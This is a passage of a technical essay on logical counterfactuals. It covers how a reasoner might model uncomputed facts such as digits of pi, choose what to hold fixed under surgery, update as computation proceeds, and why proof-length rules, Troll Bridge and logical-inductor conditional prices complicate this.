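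Interventions on programs otherwise behave like the surgery on exogenous facts. Icard describes a race in which the tortoise starts one place ahead and moves one place at each step. At each step, the hare stays put with probability 3/4 and otherwise jumps one to seven places, with each distance equally likely. If we put the hare at position 1 after the first step, the probability that it has caught up after the second is about 0.21. Conditioning on its being there gives the same probability.

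With evidence the two differ, as they did for the printout. Suppose the hare jumped one place at the first step, rested at the second, and jumped three places at the third, drawing level with the tortoise at position 4. Icard keeps the hare's second and third moves as they were, because they are part of the evidence. If the hare had stayed put at the first step, it would therefore have been at position 3 after the third, one place behind. To catch up at the fourth step, it would have to jump at least two places, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

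Icard also notes that a program's variables can depend on each other in ways that nobody would call causal. For example, "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" works the same way as "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken". So a reasoner can put arithmetic and physical mechanisms in the same program without deciding which dependencies are causal.

She may not be able to work out all the arrows, though. In Icard's definition, one variable directly influences another if two interventions that differ only in the value of the first variable, with everything else held fixed, lead to different values of the second. She will eventually find such a pair, if it exists, by trying interventions one after another, but there is no general method for confirming that none exists. So even the causal structure of a program she wrote herself may be among the facts she hasn't computed.

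## Choosing what stays fixed when a fact is changed

More than one model can pass the checks for independence. For example, three uncomputed facts can be independent in pairs even though any two determine the third. The reasoner then has to make one of them a function of the other two, and she can't work out which one from her probabilities. This choice can reverse her counterfactuals without changing her bets.

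### One distribution, two answers

Let X be the parity of the 100th decimal of pi and Y the parity of the 101st, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. Let Z = X xor Y, which is 1 if the two parities differ and 0 if they match. A reasoner who has computed none of the three gives each combination of X and Y a probability of 1/4, so X and Y are independent. X and Z are also independent, because learning the parity of the first digit doesn't change the probability that the second digit's parity matches it.

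The reasoner can make X and Y exogenous and set Z = X xor Y (the XY model), or make X and Z exogenous and set Y = X xor Z (the XZ model). Each combination of values has the same probability in both models.

The 100th decimal is a 9 and the 101st is an 8, so X = 1, Y = 0 and Z = 1. Suppose she computes all this and then asks what would have been true if X had been 0. The XY model keeps Y at 0, so the 101st decimal would still have been even and Z would have been 0. The XZ model keeps Z at 1, so Y would have been 1 and the 101st decimal would have been odd.

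(She could also make Y and Z exogenous and compute X from them. Setting X to 0 would then leave Y = 0 and Z = 1, which she can see is contradictory. Yudkowsky's rule against such worlds excludes this model for questions about X, but it allows the other two.)

The models give different results even if she has computed only that Y = 0. Under do(X = 0), Y is certain to stay 0 in the XY model. In the XZ model, she infers from Y = 0 that X and Z are equal, but each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting X to 0 then makes Y equal to Z, so Y stays 0 with probability only 1/2.

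### Why evidence separates the models

Before she has any evidence, both models give Y = 0 probability 1/2 under do(X = 0). They agree because they have the same distribution and X is exogenous in both, so intervening on X gives the same result as conditioning on it.

Given evidence about the actual case, Pearl's three steps carry the exogenous values over to the hypothetical one. The XY model carries over Y, and the XZ model carries over Z. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* distinguishes interventions, which concern the distribution within each hypothetical world, from counterfactuals, which concern the joint distribution across worlds.

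Write Y₀ for the value Y takes when X is set to 0, and Y₁ for its value when X is set to 1. Many joint distributions give each of these a 50% chance of being 1:

| Model | Y₀ = 0, Y₁ = 0 | Y₀ = 0, Y₁ = 1 | Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0 | Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XY | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| XZ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Separate bits | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last model, one hidden bit determines Y if X = 0, and an independent hidden bit determines Y if X = 1. Someone who has seen X = 1 and Y = 0 can infer that Y₁ = 0 but learns nothing about Y₀. Mixtures of these models can give "Y would still have been 0" any probability from 0 to 1.

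The machine that printed "odd", which is right nine times in ten, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Setting the digit to even gave a printout of "even" with probability 0.9, but that calculation used a single variable for whether the machine is right about either parity. Suppose instead that one variable determines whether it is right about odd digits and another whether it is right about even digits, and that these are independent and each has a 0.9 chance of being right. The report she read was correct with probability 0.9, and in that case the machine would also have been right about an even digit with probability 0.9. If the report was wrong, the digit was already even and the printout would still have been "odd". The counterfactual probability of an "even" printout is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If each accuracy is still 0.9 but the machine can never be wrong about both parities,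 the probability is 0.8.

The answer for the machine lies between 0.8 and 0.9, but the answer for the two decimals could be anything. The printout depends strongly on the digit, so people can disagree only slightly about how the printout would have changed.

### Thin counterfactuals

The xor example comes from Nisan's 2018 forum post *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*. You guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But someone could instead hold fixed the fact that the guess and the coin differed, and conclude that the coin would have landed heads.

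Nisan wants a concept of counterfactual that includes both choices, and calls it "thin". The post gives three definitions, each more general than the last.

1. A and C are independent, and all values of C are equally likely. A thin counterfactual is a choice, for each value a of A, of a permutation φ(a) of the values of C.
2. A and Y have any joint distribution. A thin counterfactual is a new variable, independent of A, which together with A carries exactly the same information as A and Y do.
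3. Only the probabilities of Y for each value of A are given. A thin counterfactual is a source of randomness and a rule that combines it with A to produce Y, possibly with some further randomness, so that the probabilities come out right.

A reply under *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* shows how the permutations give answers. If you observed A = a and C = c, then had you observed A = a′, you would also have observed

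C = φ(a′)(φ(a)⁻¹(c))

Inverting the permutation for the actual case turns the observed value into a background value, and applying the permutation for the hypothetical case to that background value gives the hypothetical value of C. If every φ(a) leaves the values unchanged, C stays the same, as in the XY model. If φ(0) leaves them unchanged and φ(1) swaps them, the formula gives the XZ model.

Whole digits allow many more choices. If we change the 100th decimal from 9 to 8, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair the ten possible values of the 101st decimal before the change with the ten possible values after it. One pairing keeps the 101st decimal the same. Another keeps the last digit of the two decimals' sum, so an 8 in the 101st place becomes a 9.

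The second definition is stricter about the machine. Whichever parity holds, its printout is correct with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, so the cases match only if correct reports are paired with correct reports. This gives 0.9. The separate accuracies that led to 0.81 require the third definition.

### What makes a counterfactual thick

Nisan says that calling one thin counterfactual better than the others relies on a thick concept. Pearl's counterfactual is thick because it uses a causal model in which the guess doesn't affect the coin. One commenter pointed out that even this assumption depends on some physics. If you call out your guess before the toss, your voice might disturb the coin slightly, whereas if you guess after it has landed, a different guess could not have turned it over.

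*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes Pearl as saying that, unlike in theories based on similarity, counterfactuals "rest directly on the mechanisms" that produce the worlds. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) argues that a causal counterfactual generally holds fixed whatever the "if" clause doesn't causally influence. In the coin example, this rule holds fixed how the coin landed but not whether the guess matched.

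A structural causal model doesn't supply this thickness by itself. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) points out that in such a model the actual and hypothetical worlds share the same noise values by stipulation. This is reasonable for the coin because the noise corresponds to a physical process. With X, Y and Z, the reasoner chose which variables to call noise, and had two equally good ways to do so.

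Y can be defined as X xor Z just as Z can be defined as X xor Y, so Z's definition doesn't settle which of them should change. Either a part or a whole can seem the natural thing to keep fixed. For example, there are 25 primes up to 100. Apart from 2, 11 of them leave remainder 1 on division by 4 and 13 leave remainder 3. If 12 had left remainder 1, there could have been 26 primes in total, or still 25 with only 12 leaving remainder 3. Someone who listed both kinds and added them up will probably say 26. Someone who used a formula that counts primes without listing them, and found the 13 by subtraction, may prefer to keep the total at 25.

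Definitions cause the same trouble with physical quantities. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, use the example of total cholesterol, which in their simplest version is the sum of LDL and HDL. A standard causal model lets the modeller set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although 120 + 70 = 190. They call changing only the total an ambiguous intervention, because many different changes in LDL and HDL would produce the same total. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) divides a day among four activities that must add up to 24 hours. If someone starts spending more time on one activity and less on another, nothing in the definition makes this an intervention on one rather than the other.

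Beckers and colleagues handle this by adding to the model a list of permitted combinations of values and an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. In one example, a temperature appears in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. An equation sets the Celsius variable to 35, and a patient suffers heatstroke at 40 or above. If the modeller sets only the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the Celsius variable stays at 35 and no permitted combination remains. If she first disconnects the Celsius variable, the conversion formula makes it 40 and the patient has heatstroke.

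The same method works for the decimals. The model gives X, Y and Z separate equations that set them to 1, 0 and 1, and permits only combinations where Z = X xor Y. Setting X to 0 while Y and Z keep their equations leaves no permitted combination. Disconnecting Z from its equation gives the answer of the XY model, and disconnecting Y gives the answer of the XZ model. Disconnecting both leaves two solutions. The modeller can therefore specify exactly which variables to disconnect, but the method doesn't determine which ones. The choice is easy for temperature, because both scales describe the same quantity.

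Nisan claims that nobody has formalised a thick concept for logical uncertainty, and that the best available tool, logical induction, supplies only a joint distribution. A joint distribution gives no reason to hold Y fixed instead of Z. People have proposed several rules for choosing between them.

### Keeping the simpler fact

One commenter on Nisan's post suggests ranking sentences by simplicity and keeping the simpler one fixed. "The 101st decimal of pi is even" is shorter than "the 100th and 101st decimals of pi differ in parity", so Y stays fixed and Z changes. The same commenter objects that one can take any two of three related facts as basic and define the third from them. A language with a short word for "differs in parity from its predecessor" and only a long phrase for "even" would reverse the ranking. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* notes a similar problem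 for a modeller who interprets a physical action as the least complex intervention that fits it, since she then needs a theory of the complexity of actions.

*An approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the Demski prior*, a post from 2015, turns the preference for short sentences into a procedure. The procedure starts with a theory that contains only the supposition. It then draws sentences at random, giving a sentence of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and adds each one that is true and consistent with the theory so far. The probability of a sentence under the supposition is the chance that it follows from the final theory. These probabilities are coherent, but nobody could compute them exactly, because the procedure refers to all the truths of arithmetic.

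Suppose X is 0. The true sentences "Y = 0" and "Z = 1" can't both be added to the theory, so whichever comes up first excludes the other. If "Z = 1" is ten bits longer than "Y = 0", then "Y = 0" comes up first with probability 1,024/1,025.

That calculation ignores the other sentences. The axioms of arithmetic are few and short, and together they determine every digit of pi. A consistent theory in which the 100th decimal is even must therefore reject at least one of them. The procedure keeps short truths where it can, so it may well reject an axiom, and the neighbouring decimal would then depend on what the altered arithmetic implies. The post warns that its intuitions about the results may be very wrong.

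A ranking also commits the reasoner to a causal graph. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* proves that three conditions are equivalent for any rule that assigns a world to each supposition: the rule always picks the best world according to some score, it follows the arrows of some graph without loops, and it has no cycles. A cycle is a sequence of suppositions that are assigned at least two different worlds, where each supposition after the first is true in the world assigned to the one before it, and the first is true in the world assigned to the last.

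In the decimals example, this means a reasoner can't treat X, Y and Z alike by keeping Y when she changes X, keeping X when she changes Z, and keeping Z when she changes Y. Under that rule, if X had been 0, then Z would have been 0. If Z had been 0, then Y would have been 1. If Y had been 1, then X would have been 0. These counterfactuals form a cycle through three different worlds, so no score or graph without loops can produce the rule. Any ranking has to favour one of the three facts over the others.

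### Keeping what came first

Physical causes come before their effects, and the order of a computation might similarly determine which mathematical facts depend on which. When X is changed, the reasoner would keep every result that she or the machine reached before X and recompute the later ones. A reasoner who finds Z by comparing the two decimals finds it last, so she would recompute it, which seems right.

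But the order belongs to the algorithm and not to pi. Most programs produce the digits from left to right. David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a formula in 1997 that removes the need for this in base 16:

π = Σₖ≥₀ (1/16ᵏ) · [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)]

Multiplying both sides by 16^1,000,000 puts the hexadecimal digit at position 1,000,001 immediately after the point, so only the fractional part is needed. For most terms, finding that part requires only the remainder when a power of 16 is divided by a fairly small number. For example, the term with k = 1 contains 4 × 16^999,999 / 9. Successive powers of 16 leave remainders 7, 4, 1, repeating, when divided by 9. Since 999,999 is a multiple of 3, the remainder is 1, and this piece contributes 4/9. Repeated squaring finds such remainders quickly even for large denominators, and the program never works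 out the first million digits.

A program can therefore compute the digit at position 1,000,001 before the one at position 1,000,000, or without it. Slower methods can do the same for decimal digits. Which digit is computed earlier depends on the program and the run, so it can't be a property of the abstract result node, which stands for a result however anyone reaches it.

Even two left-to-right programs can give different results when a digit is changed. Suppose each program stores the part of pi it has not yet printed as a fraction, which after 99 decimals is 0.98214…. At each step it multiplies the fraction by 10 and prints the whole part. One program then subtracts the digit it printed, and the other drops everything before the decimal point. Both print the correct digits of pi. If the 100th decimal is held at 8 instead of 9, the program that drops the whole part still prints 8 next.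 The program that subtracts has 9.8214… − 8 = 1.8214… left, so it prints 18 next, which isn't a digit.

The reasoner could use the order of her own calculations instead. Then two people with the same knowledge of pi would give different counterfactuals because they had worked in different orders.

A related proposal is to hold fixed what she currently knows. *Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* proposes that a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent only while she doesn't know its "if" clause to be false. Before trying to factorise 3871, she can suppose that it is prime and infer that 3 × 3871 = 11613 is not prime. Once she finds that 3871 = 7 × 7 × 79, she can no longer suppose this. She therefore never has to suppose a known contradiction, and she gets definite answers about the decimals. If she knows only that Y = 0, then supposing X = 0 gives Z = 0. If she knows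 only that Z = 1, the same supposition gives Y = 1.

However, a rule that keeps everything she knows also keeps the machine's printout of "odd", so it has the same drawback as conditioning.

### Following the proofs

The structure of proofs might supply the arrows. A commenter on *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* suggests choosing a standard theorem-prover and drawing an arrow to each truth from the statements used directly in the prover's first proof of it. Supposing that a truth is false could then affect only what is downstream of it. The commenter recognizes that universal statements are a problem for this rule. If 12 × 13 were odd, it would be false that the product of two consecutive numbers is always even. But a prover establishes that law by a general argument, so the law isn't downstream of the case of 12 and 13, and the rule would still treat the law as true.

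Another approach compares the lengths of proofs. In 2015 Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that B is a genuine counterfactual consequence of A if the shortest proof that A implies B is much shorter than the shortest proof that A implies not-B. This explains why some impossible suppositions are easier to reason about than others. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* observes that mathematicians can say fairly confidently what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because the theorem's proof is very long. But mathematicians also reasoned mostly coherently in naive set theory before Russell found his paradox, even though the theory's axioms lead to a contradiction in a few lines.

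Proof length does not clearly settle the case of the two decimals. Suppose that X = 0. We can prove Y = 0 directly by calculating the 101st decimal. We can also prove Y = 1 by calculating the 100th, finding that it is odd, and using the principle that a contradiction implies anything. The two calculations are about equally long. If Y were instead the parity of the fifth decimal, the direct proof would be much shorter, and the rule would keep Y's value. If Y were the parity of the millionth, the proof using the contradiction would be shorter.

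*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a program that chooses between two actions and for which the rule gives a wrong answer. Action 2 gives a reward of 5. Action 1 gives 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent (its axioms never lead to a contradiction) and 0 if it isn't. The program takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that action 1 gives 10.

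Peano arithmetic can prove that if the program takes action 1, it gets 0. Suppose the program takes action 1 and gets 10, which happens only if the axioms are consistent. The program must then have found a proof that action 1 gives 10. Peano arithmetic can prove that this proof exists, and therefore that the program takes action 1 and gets 10. It can then prove that its own axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, which contradicts the assumption.

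So there is a proof that action 1 pays 0 and no proof that it pays 10, which makes the counterfactual payment 0 under the conjecture. But Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, so action 1 would have paid 10. According to the post, the error comes from inferring "its search for a proof succeeded" from "the program takes action 1". Surgery prevents this kind of reasoning from effect to cause by cutting the arrows into the variable. The post's conclusion is that nobody yet has a good counterpart of this cut for logic.

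*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic to the assumptions and compares proofs from the enlarged set. The short proof then gives a payment of 10, but a later note reports a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless bases a system of prices on proof lengths. Proof lengths can also differ greatly between equivalent formal systems. A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* points out that if agents may use the theorems they already have as axioms, different agents will find different dependencies natural.

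### Whether the claim still holds

Nisan's claim appears to hold in 2026 if a thick concept means a general rule that selects the right counterfactual for uncomputed facts. Philosophers have produced several formal theories of counterpossibles, but these take the selection as an input. In Huang and Wen's 2026 logic, each model includes a function that picks out the relevant worlds for every supposition. The logic restricts this function, for example by requiring that a metaphysically possible supposition lead to metaphysically possible worlds. But one model can send "X = 0" to worlds where Y is 0 and another to worlds where Y is 1.

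In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek surveys three families of theory. The first ranks impossible worlds by similarity, the second extends causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, and the third treats an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. Kocurek thinks that the problem is solvable but that the best solution is still an open question. He suspects no single ranking or graph works in every case, and suggests developing rankings and graphs for particular applications.

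Kocurek favours changes of meaning, but in the example of the two decimals these don't settle the choice between the XY and XZ models. "The 100th decimal of pi is even" becomes true if "pi" refers to a slightly smaller number. If that number is smaller than pi by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, its 100th and 101st decimals are 8 and 8, which agrees with the XY model. If it is smaller by 9 × 10⁻¹⁰¹, they are 8 and 9, which agrees with the XZ model, and the number is slightly closer to pi. Kocurek says that people consider only a small set of reasonable reinterpretations, but both of these seem reasonable.

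For a single program, the reasoner can avoid this choice by using Icard's method, which holds a variable fixed while the program runs. Suppose one program stores the two parities and later reports Y. Another stores X and Z, as a backup system might, and computes Y from them. If the stored X is held at 0, the first program reports Y = 0 and the second reports Y = 1. Each result is correct for its own program. But if the reasoner's model has a single node for X that feeds both programs, she has to decide whether Y or Z stays fixed before she can predict what either program would report.

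## Updating the model as the computation proceeds

A reasoner continues computing after she has decided what to hold fixed and can answer counterfactual questions. She may work out a digit she was unsure of, which gives a value to a variable already in her model. Or she may prove that two facts she had treated as independent are connected, so her model had the wrong variables or arrows. Learning a value is much less likely to invalidate her earlier answers than learning of a connection.

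### Learning a value

In a fixed model, each setting of the exogenous variables determines Yₓ, the value Y takes when surgery sets X to x. As the reasoner learns more, the probabilities of the settings change, but the value of Yₓ under each setting stays the same.

Suppose she is about to learn one of several results e, and the model already gives each of them a probability. By Pearl's three steps, her answer after learning e will be P(Yₓ = y | e). The average of these possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, equals

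Σₑ P(e) · P(Yₓ = y | e) = Σₑ P(Yₓ = y and e) = P(Yₓ = y)

As the computation proceeds, the reasoner's answer may rise or fall, but its expected next value equals its current value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

The same property limits the probability of large swings. If her answer now is 0.1, the probability that it ever reaches 0.9 is at most 1/9, because a higher probability would raise the average above 0.1.

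The machine that pays $100 when a digit of pi is a 7 works with probability 0.9, and it paid nothing. Before computing the digit, the reasoner therefore gave probability 0.89 to the claim that the machine would have paid if the digit had been a 7. If she computes the digit and it isn't a 7, the missing payment is no evidence against the machine, and her answer becomes 0.90. If it is a 7, the machine must be broken, and her answer becomes 0. Given the missing payment, the digit is a 7 with probability 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011, so her expected answer after computing it is 0.989 × 0.90, or 0.89, the same as before. When she finds that the digit is a 4, her answer rises to 0.90, and computing more of pi doesn't change it.

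Conditioning now fails because the probability that the digit is a 7 is 0, which makes the probability of a payment given a 7 equal to 0/0. Surgery never divides by the probability of the value it sets. It needs only the probability that the machine works, so she can still ask what the machine would have done with a 7. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same division by zero for an agent that knows what it will do and tries to condition on doing something else.

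Conditional probabilities also lack the martingale property before she knows the digit. At the start, the probability of a payment given a 7 is 0.9. It will be 1 if she sees a payment and 0 if she doesn't. She gives a payment a probability of only 0.09, so she expects the conditional probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.09 on average. The average would stay at 0.9 only if she weighted the two outcomes by their probabilities given a 7.

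### Learning a relation

Let a = 678 × 987 and b = 987 × 678 again be separate exogenous variables, each equal to 669186 or 669168 with probability 1/2. This model led the reasoner to sell the ticket on a = b for $0.50. In it, the probability that b = 669168 stays at 1/2 whether the reasoner applies do(a = 669168) or conditions on a = 669168.

She then proves that a = b. The proof rules out two of the four combinations and leaves the other two equally likely. In the frozen model, which keeps its original variables, equations and prior, surgery on a still doesn't affect b, so the probability that b = 669168 stays at 1/2. In a rebuilt model with one shared node for the product, surgery on that node changes both a and b, so the probability that b = 669168 is 1.

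The frozen answer is stable, but it allows 678 × 987 to differ from 987 × 678, which she now knows is impossible. Yudkowsky's rule against imagining worlds one can see to be contradictory rules out this answer. The rebuilt answer satisfies the rule but contradicts her previous answer, although the question hasn't changed and she has observed nothing new outside her own reasoning.

Rebuilding the model also loses the martingale property. Suppose her source had made her 90% sure of 669186, so that each product has probability 0.1 of being 669168. Before she checks whether a = b, she gives b = 669168 probability 0.1 under do(a = 669168). Her old model gives a = b probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If she finds that the products are equal and merges them, her answer will be 1. If she finds that they differ, b must be whichever candidate a is not, and a model rebuilt on that basis will give 0. Her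 expected answer after checking is therefore 0.82, far above her present 0.1. When the two candidates are equally likely, the expected and present answers are both 1/2, so that case doesn't reveal the failure.

If she conditions the old model instead, her answer becomes 0.01/0.82 (about 0.012) when a = b and 1/2 when a ≠ b. The probability-weighted average is still 0.1.

Instead of merging the nodes for a and b, the reasoner could keep both and add an arrow from b to a that sets a equal to b. The probabilities would then agree with the proof, but surgery on a would cut that arrow and leave b at 1/2. A rebuilt model preserves a proved equality under surgery only if the two facts share a node or the new arrows lead from the fact being set to the other.

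The reasoner cannot account for some logical connections by conditioning within her existing model. When she noticed that divisibility by 6 and divisibility by 10 both require an even number, the observation ruled out none of the four combinations of answers, but it changed their probabilities. Her model had no variable for evenness, so she had to add one.

### Three ways to carry on

She can therefore keep the old model and condition it on each result, rebuild the model whenever she finds a connection, or freeze the model at a chosen time and ignore later results. The table gives the probability of b = 669168 under do(a = 669168) for each of these three policies.

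| Policy | At the start | After proving a = b | After computing that a = 669186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition the old model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rebuild at each step | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Freeze at the start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

By the end of the computation, conditioning and rebuilding give opposite answers about whether surgery on a changes b. In the conditioned model, the reasoner has learned that b is 669186, and surgery on a leaves b at that value. In the rebuilt model, a and b are the same variable, so surgery on a changes b too.

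### Conditioning the old model

Keeping the same model is the policy that takes the least computation, because each result only changes the weights of combinations already in the model. The policy has failed if the reasoner gets a result to which the model gave probability 0, finds a connection the model can't express, or can see that her answers describe contradictory worlds.

To avoid the second failure, she might start with a model large enough to give a probability to every sentence of arithmetic. She could then condition on any proof without having to rebuild the model. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that, for any computable probability distribution that updates on proofs in this way, someone can present the proofs in an order that prevents the probabilities from settling. For a wide variety of sentences x, that person can push the probability of x up or down as far as they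 like.

For example, suppose she gives x and an unrelated sentence B probability 1/2 each. The troll shows her a proof that x implies B. This rules out "x is true and B is false", which had probability 1/4, so her probability for x falls to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and the odds against x double. Ten such proofs, each with a new B, take the odds against x from 1:1 to 1,024:1. If she later proves one of the Bs, the corresponding doubling is undone, so the troll has to keep finding implications whose conclusions she hasn't settled. He can raise her probability for x by proving that not-x implies other unsettled sentences.

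This doesn't contradict the martingale property, which concerns an average over possible results, weighted by her own probabilities. A troll picks a combination of results she thought unlikely. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* sketches an argument that such manipulation is fairly easy, and that this rules out some possible ways around the problem.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* proposes a prior that avoids the original theorem's result. Its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit if the mathematician is eventually told every logical truth, whatever else she is told. But a comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the limits on how far a sentence's probability can swing depend on a weight assigned to the sentence in advance, and that these weights sum to 1. Fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01, so the probabilities of all the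 others could still swing between about 1% and 99%.

The argument for conditioning on proofs was that an agent planning for the possibility that x will be proved should use probabilities that fit that possibility. *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, a follow-up to the trolling theorem, calls the resulting model of bounded rationality "highly questionable", partly because of that theorem.

### Rebuilding at each step

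Rebuilding takes the most work, because the reasoner has to check for independence again each time she changes the model. When she adds a new connection, she also has to choose again what to hold fixed. The sign of failure is that her answer to a counterfactual changes only because she has thought longer.

The reasoner can't rebuild the model without limit either. If she keeps adding the arithmetic she has proved, the model will eventually contain several formulas for pi that each make the digit 4, and she will have to choose which of them surgery overrides.

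*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* uses a problem called Troll Bridge to show what an agent can lose if its counterfactuals must agree with whatever it has proved. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

Suppose the agent judges crossing by what it can prove, and suppose it had a proof that crossing leads to −10. It would then cross only if it also had a proof of something incompatible. In that case arithmetic would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there were a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing would lead to −10. The agent can prove this implication itself. According to Löb's theorem, which Demski and Garrabrant use to explain the agent that takes five dollars instead of ten, an agent that can prove that a proof of P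 would make P true can also prove P. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10 and stays put, although the bridge would have held if arithmetic is consistent.

Surgery avoids this in a causal model that treats the consistency of arithmetic as an exogenous fact. Setting the action to "cross" cuts the link from the inconsistency to the crossing, so crossing yields 10 with the probability the agent assigns to consistency. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* blocks the argument at the same step by letting an agent expect crossing to go well even after proving that it goes badly.

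The post discusses a permissive view of how far counterfactuals may depart from proofs. On this view, almost any counterfactual belief is reasonable, much as probability theory allows many different priors. The main constraint is that if B is true and A would have been true given B, then A is true. The frozen and rebuilt models of the two products both satisfy this constraint, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing in either model.

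The post rejects the permissive view because of a Dutch book, claiming that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. In the example of the two products, suppose the reasoner uses the frozen answer of 1/2 as a price after she has proved that a = b. For 50 cents she sells a ticket that pays $1 if b = 669168, and she refunds the price if a ≠ 669168. The buyer can't lose, because he gets $1 for his 50 cents if a = 669168 and his money back otherwise.

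This shows that she shouldn't price conditional bets by surgery in the frozen model. It is a weaker objection to the counterfactual itself, because the bet is in effect only when the supposition is true, while the counterfactual concerns what would follow if the supposition were false and someone made it true. The objection has more force for actions, since an agent can make the supposition true by acting.

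The post proposes a middle position, in which counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in situations that actually arise, but an agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. The two can then differ inside a hypothetical argument like the one about the bridge. The post does not yet offer a theory that does this.

### Freezing at a chosen time

A frozen model takes little computation to maintain, and its answers never change. But the reasoner must choose when to freeze it, and she cannot use anything she learns afterwards. The reason to accept these drawbacks is that in some decision problems, an agent does better by acting on the probabilities it had before it computed some fact. Demski and Garrabrant list a general account of such behaviour, which they call logical updatelessness, among the open problems of decision theory.

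In this example, the best time for the reasoner to freeze her model is after she has proved that a = b and before she has multiplied. If she freezes it earlier, she will keep selling tickets on a = b for 50 cents even after others have noticed the mistake. If she waits until she has computed the product, the prior puts all its weight on one value. A model frozen at the best time has one shared node, gives each candidate probability 1/2, and gives b = 669168 probability 1 under surgery.

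The reasoner can't always arrange to learn the relations between logical facts before their values, but there is some reason to think that a good reasoner often would. For example, the logical inductors in *Logical Induction* learn to make the prices of a far-off digit's ten possible values add up to about 1 before they can tell which value is correct.

### What a logical inductor expects to learn

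A logical inductor has no fixed list of variables, so it never has to rebuild. *Logical Induction* proves that its prices nevertheless have an approximate form of the martingale property. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of sentences that an efficient procedure can write down, and let f(n) be some later day than n. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0 as n → ∞

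In the limit, today's price equals the price the inductor expects to set later. If it can tell that it will eventually price some sentences at 80 cents, it starts pricing them at about 80 cents now.

A logical inductor also learns relations early. If an efficient procedure writes down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. Statements of the form a × b = b × a, for particular numbers a and b, make up such a sequence. The inductor therefore eventually prices new statements of this form near $1 without multiplying anything, and the fifty-cent mistake becomes rare.

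These results concern the prices of sentences. An inductor has no operation corresponding to surgery, and the closest it has is a conditional price.

### Conditional prices when the condition is false

The conditional price of B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A, up to a maximum of 1. *Logical Induction* sets it to 1 if the price of A is 0, and proves that the conditional prices given A form a logical inductor for the original theory with A added as an axiom. For example, one could start with an inductor based only on the rules of logic and condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

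This theorem is trivial when A is false and the axioms refute it. The deductive process eventually lists enough to contradict A, and after that no allowed labelling of the sentences makes A true. A trader's holdings therefore have values on only finitely many days, so its gains can't grow without limit. Any sequence of prices is then a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

*Counterfactual Induction* argues that the trouble starts well before the refutation. The theorem about sequences of true sentences has a counterpart for false ones, whose prices approach 0 long before anyone could disprove them individually. Once those prices are near 0, traders can move the conditional prices with very little money.

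Suppose the price of B given A moves from 0.9 to 0.1. If the price of A is 0.5, the price of "A and B" has to fall from 0.45 to 0.05, a change of 0.40. If the price of A is 0.001, the price of "A and B" only has to fall from 0.0009 to 0.0001, a change of 0.0008, so the same distortion of the conditional price requires a movement one five-hundredth as large. A trader who notices the error and buys the underpriced share can expect to gain only 0.08 cents on it. And because A is false, every share in "A and B" ends up worthless however reasonable it was to expect B, so traders are never rewarded for having been right about B given A.

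The post's second objection is that people don't seem to work out conditional probabilities by division. To judge how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect the price of pencils, they imagine the shortage and ask what happens next, without first estimating how likely the shortage and the price change are together.

*Logical Induction* does not claim to solve this problem. It gives the example of a mathematician in 1993, who would have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. By 1994 the theorem had been proved, so in strict logic its falsity implied that 1 = 2. The mathematician's answer seems more reasonable, and the paper gives an informal reason to expect similar answers from an inductor. The inductor needs beliefs that allow for the theorem being false until the deductive process rules that out, and if the proof takes a long time to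 appear, those beliefs are probably sensible. But the price of the false sentence still goes to 0, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee about the prices conditional on it.

The causal model doesn't have this weakness, because surgery doesn't use the probability of the supposition. It computes answers from the equations and the reasoner's beliefs about the other variables. The inductor would have to learn the equivalent of those equations from trading, and it learns very little from trading on a condition that every trader expects to be false.

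### Prices from the lengths of proofs

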